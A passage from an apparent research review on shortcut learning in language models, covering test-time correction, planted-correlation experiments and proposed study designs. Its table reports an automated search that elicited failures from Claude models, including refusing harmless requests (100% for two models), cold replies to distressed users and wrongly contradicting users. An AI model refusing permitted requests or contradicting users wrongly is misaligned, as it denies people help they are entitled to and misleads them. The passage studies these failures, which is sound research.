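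Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, corrected models without retraining them. Their method uses a second model to write versions of a text in which only the shortcut changes, then takes a weighted average of the original model's predictions on those versions. The best variant of the method performed almost as well as models fine-tuned on data where the shortcut was balanced. This suggests that the original models already had much of the information they needed.

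### From the tested sizes to current models

Wang and colleagues tested planted correlations in models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and Shaib and colleagues did so in models of up to 13 billion. The Tülu 3 comparison goes up to 405 billion but covers only three features. Developers of the leading commercial models often do not disclose the models' sizes or training data, so outside researchers cannot make matched comparisons of them.

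Murray and colleagues did find similar failures in commercial models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Their automated search combined features of requests, scored the replies with a language model and then favoured the features that produced the worst replies. The figures below show how often each Claude model behaved inappropriately, as a percentage of 75 requests found by the search.

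| Model | Unneeded code | Cold analysis of a distressed user's request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic markets Haiku as its smallest model line and Opus as its largest, but the models' ranking differs between behaviours. The three models may also have had different training data. The percentages do not measure how often users encounter these failures, because the search targets requests that cause them. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for models in its own apps, greatly reduced the failure rates.

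Researchers could reduce the compute needed for a matched pre-training experiment by planting many correlations of different strengths in one run per model size. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten unrelated experiments within a single pre-training run by changing 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They repeated this at four model sizes, from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and found negligible interaction between the experiments. To test larger models, researchers could add planted correlations to Tülu 3's public instruction data and repeat only the training that follows pre-training, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Some of the correlations should lead to wrong answers, so that the test covers more than style.
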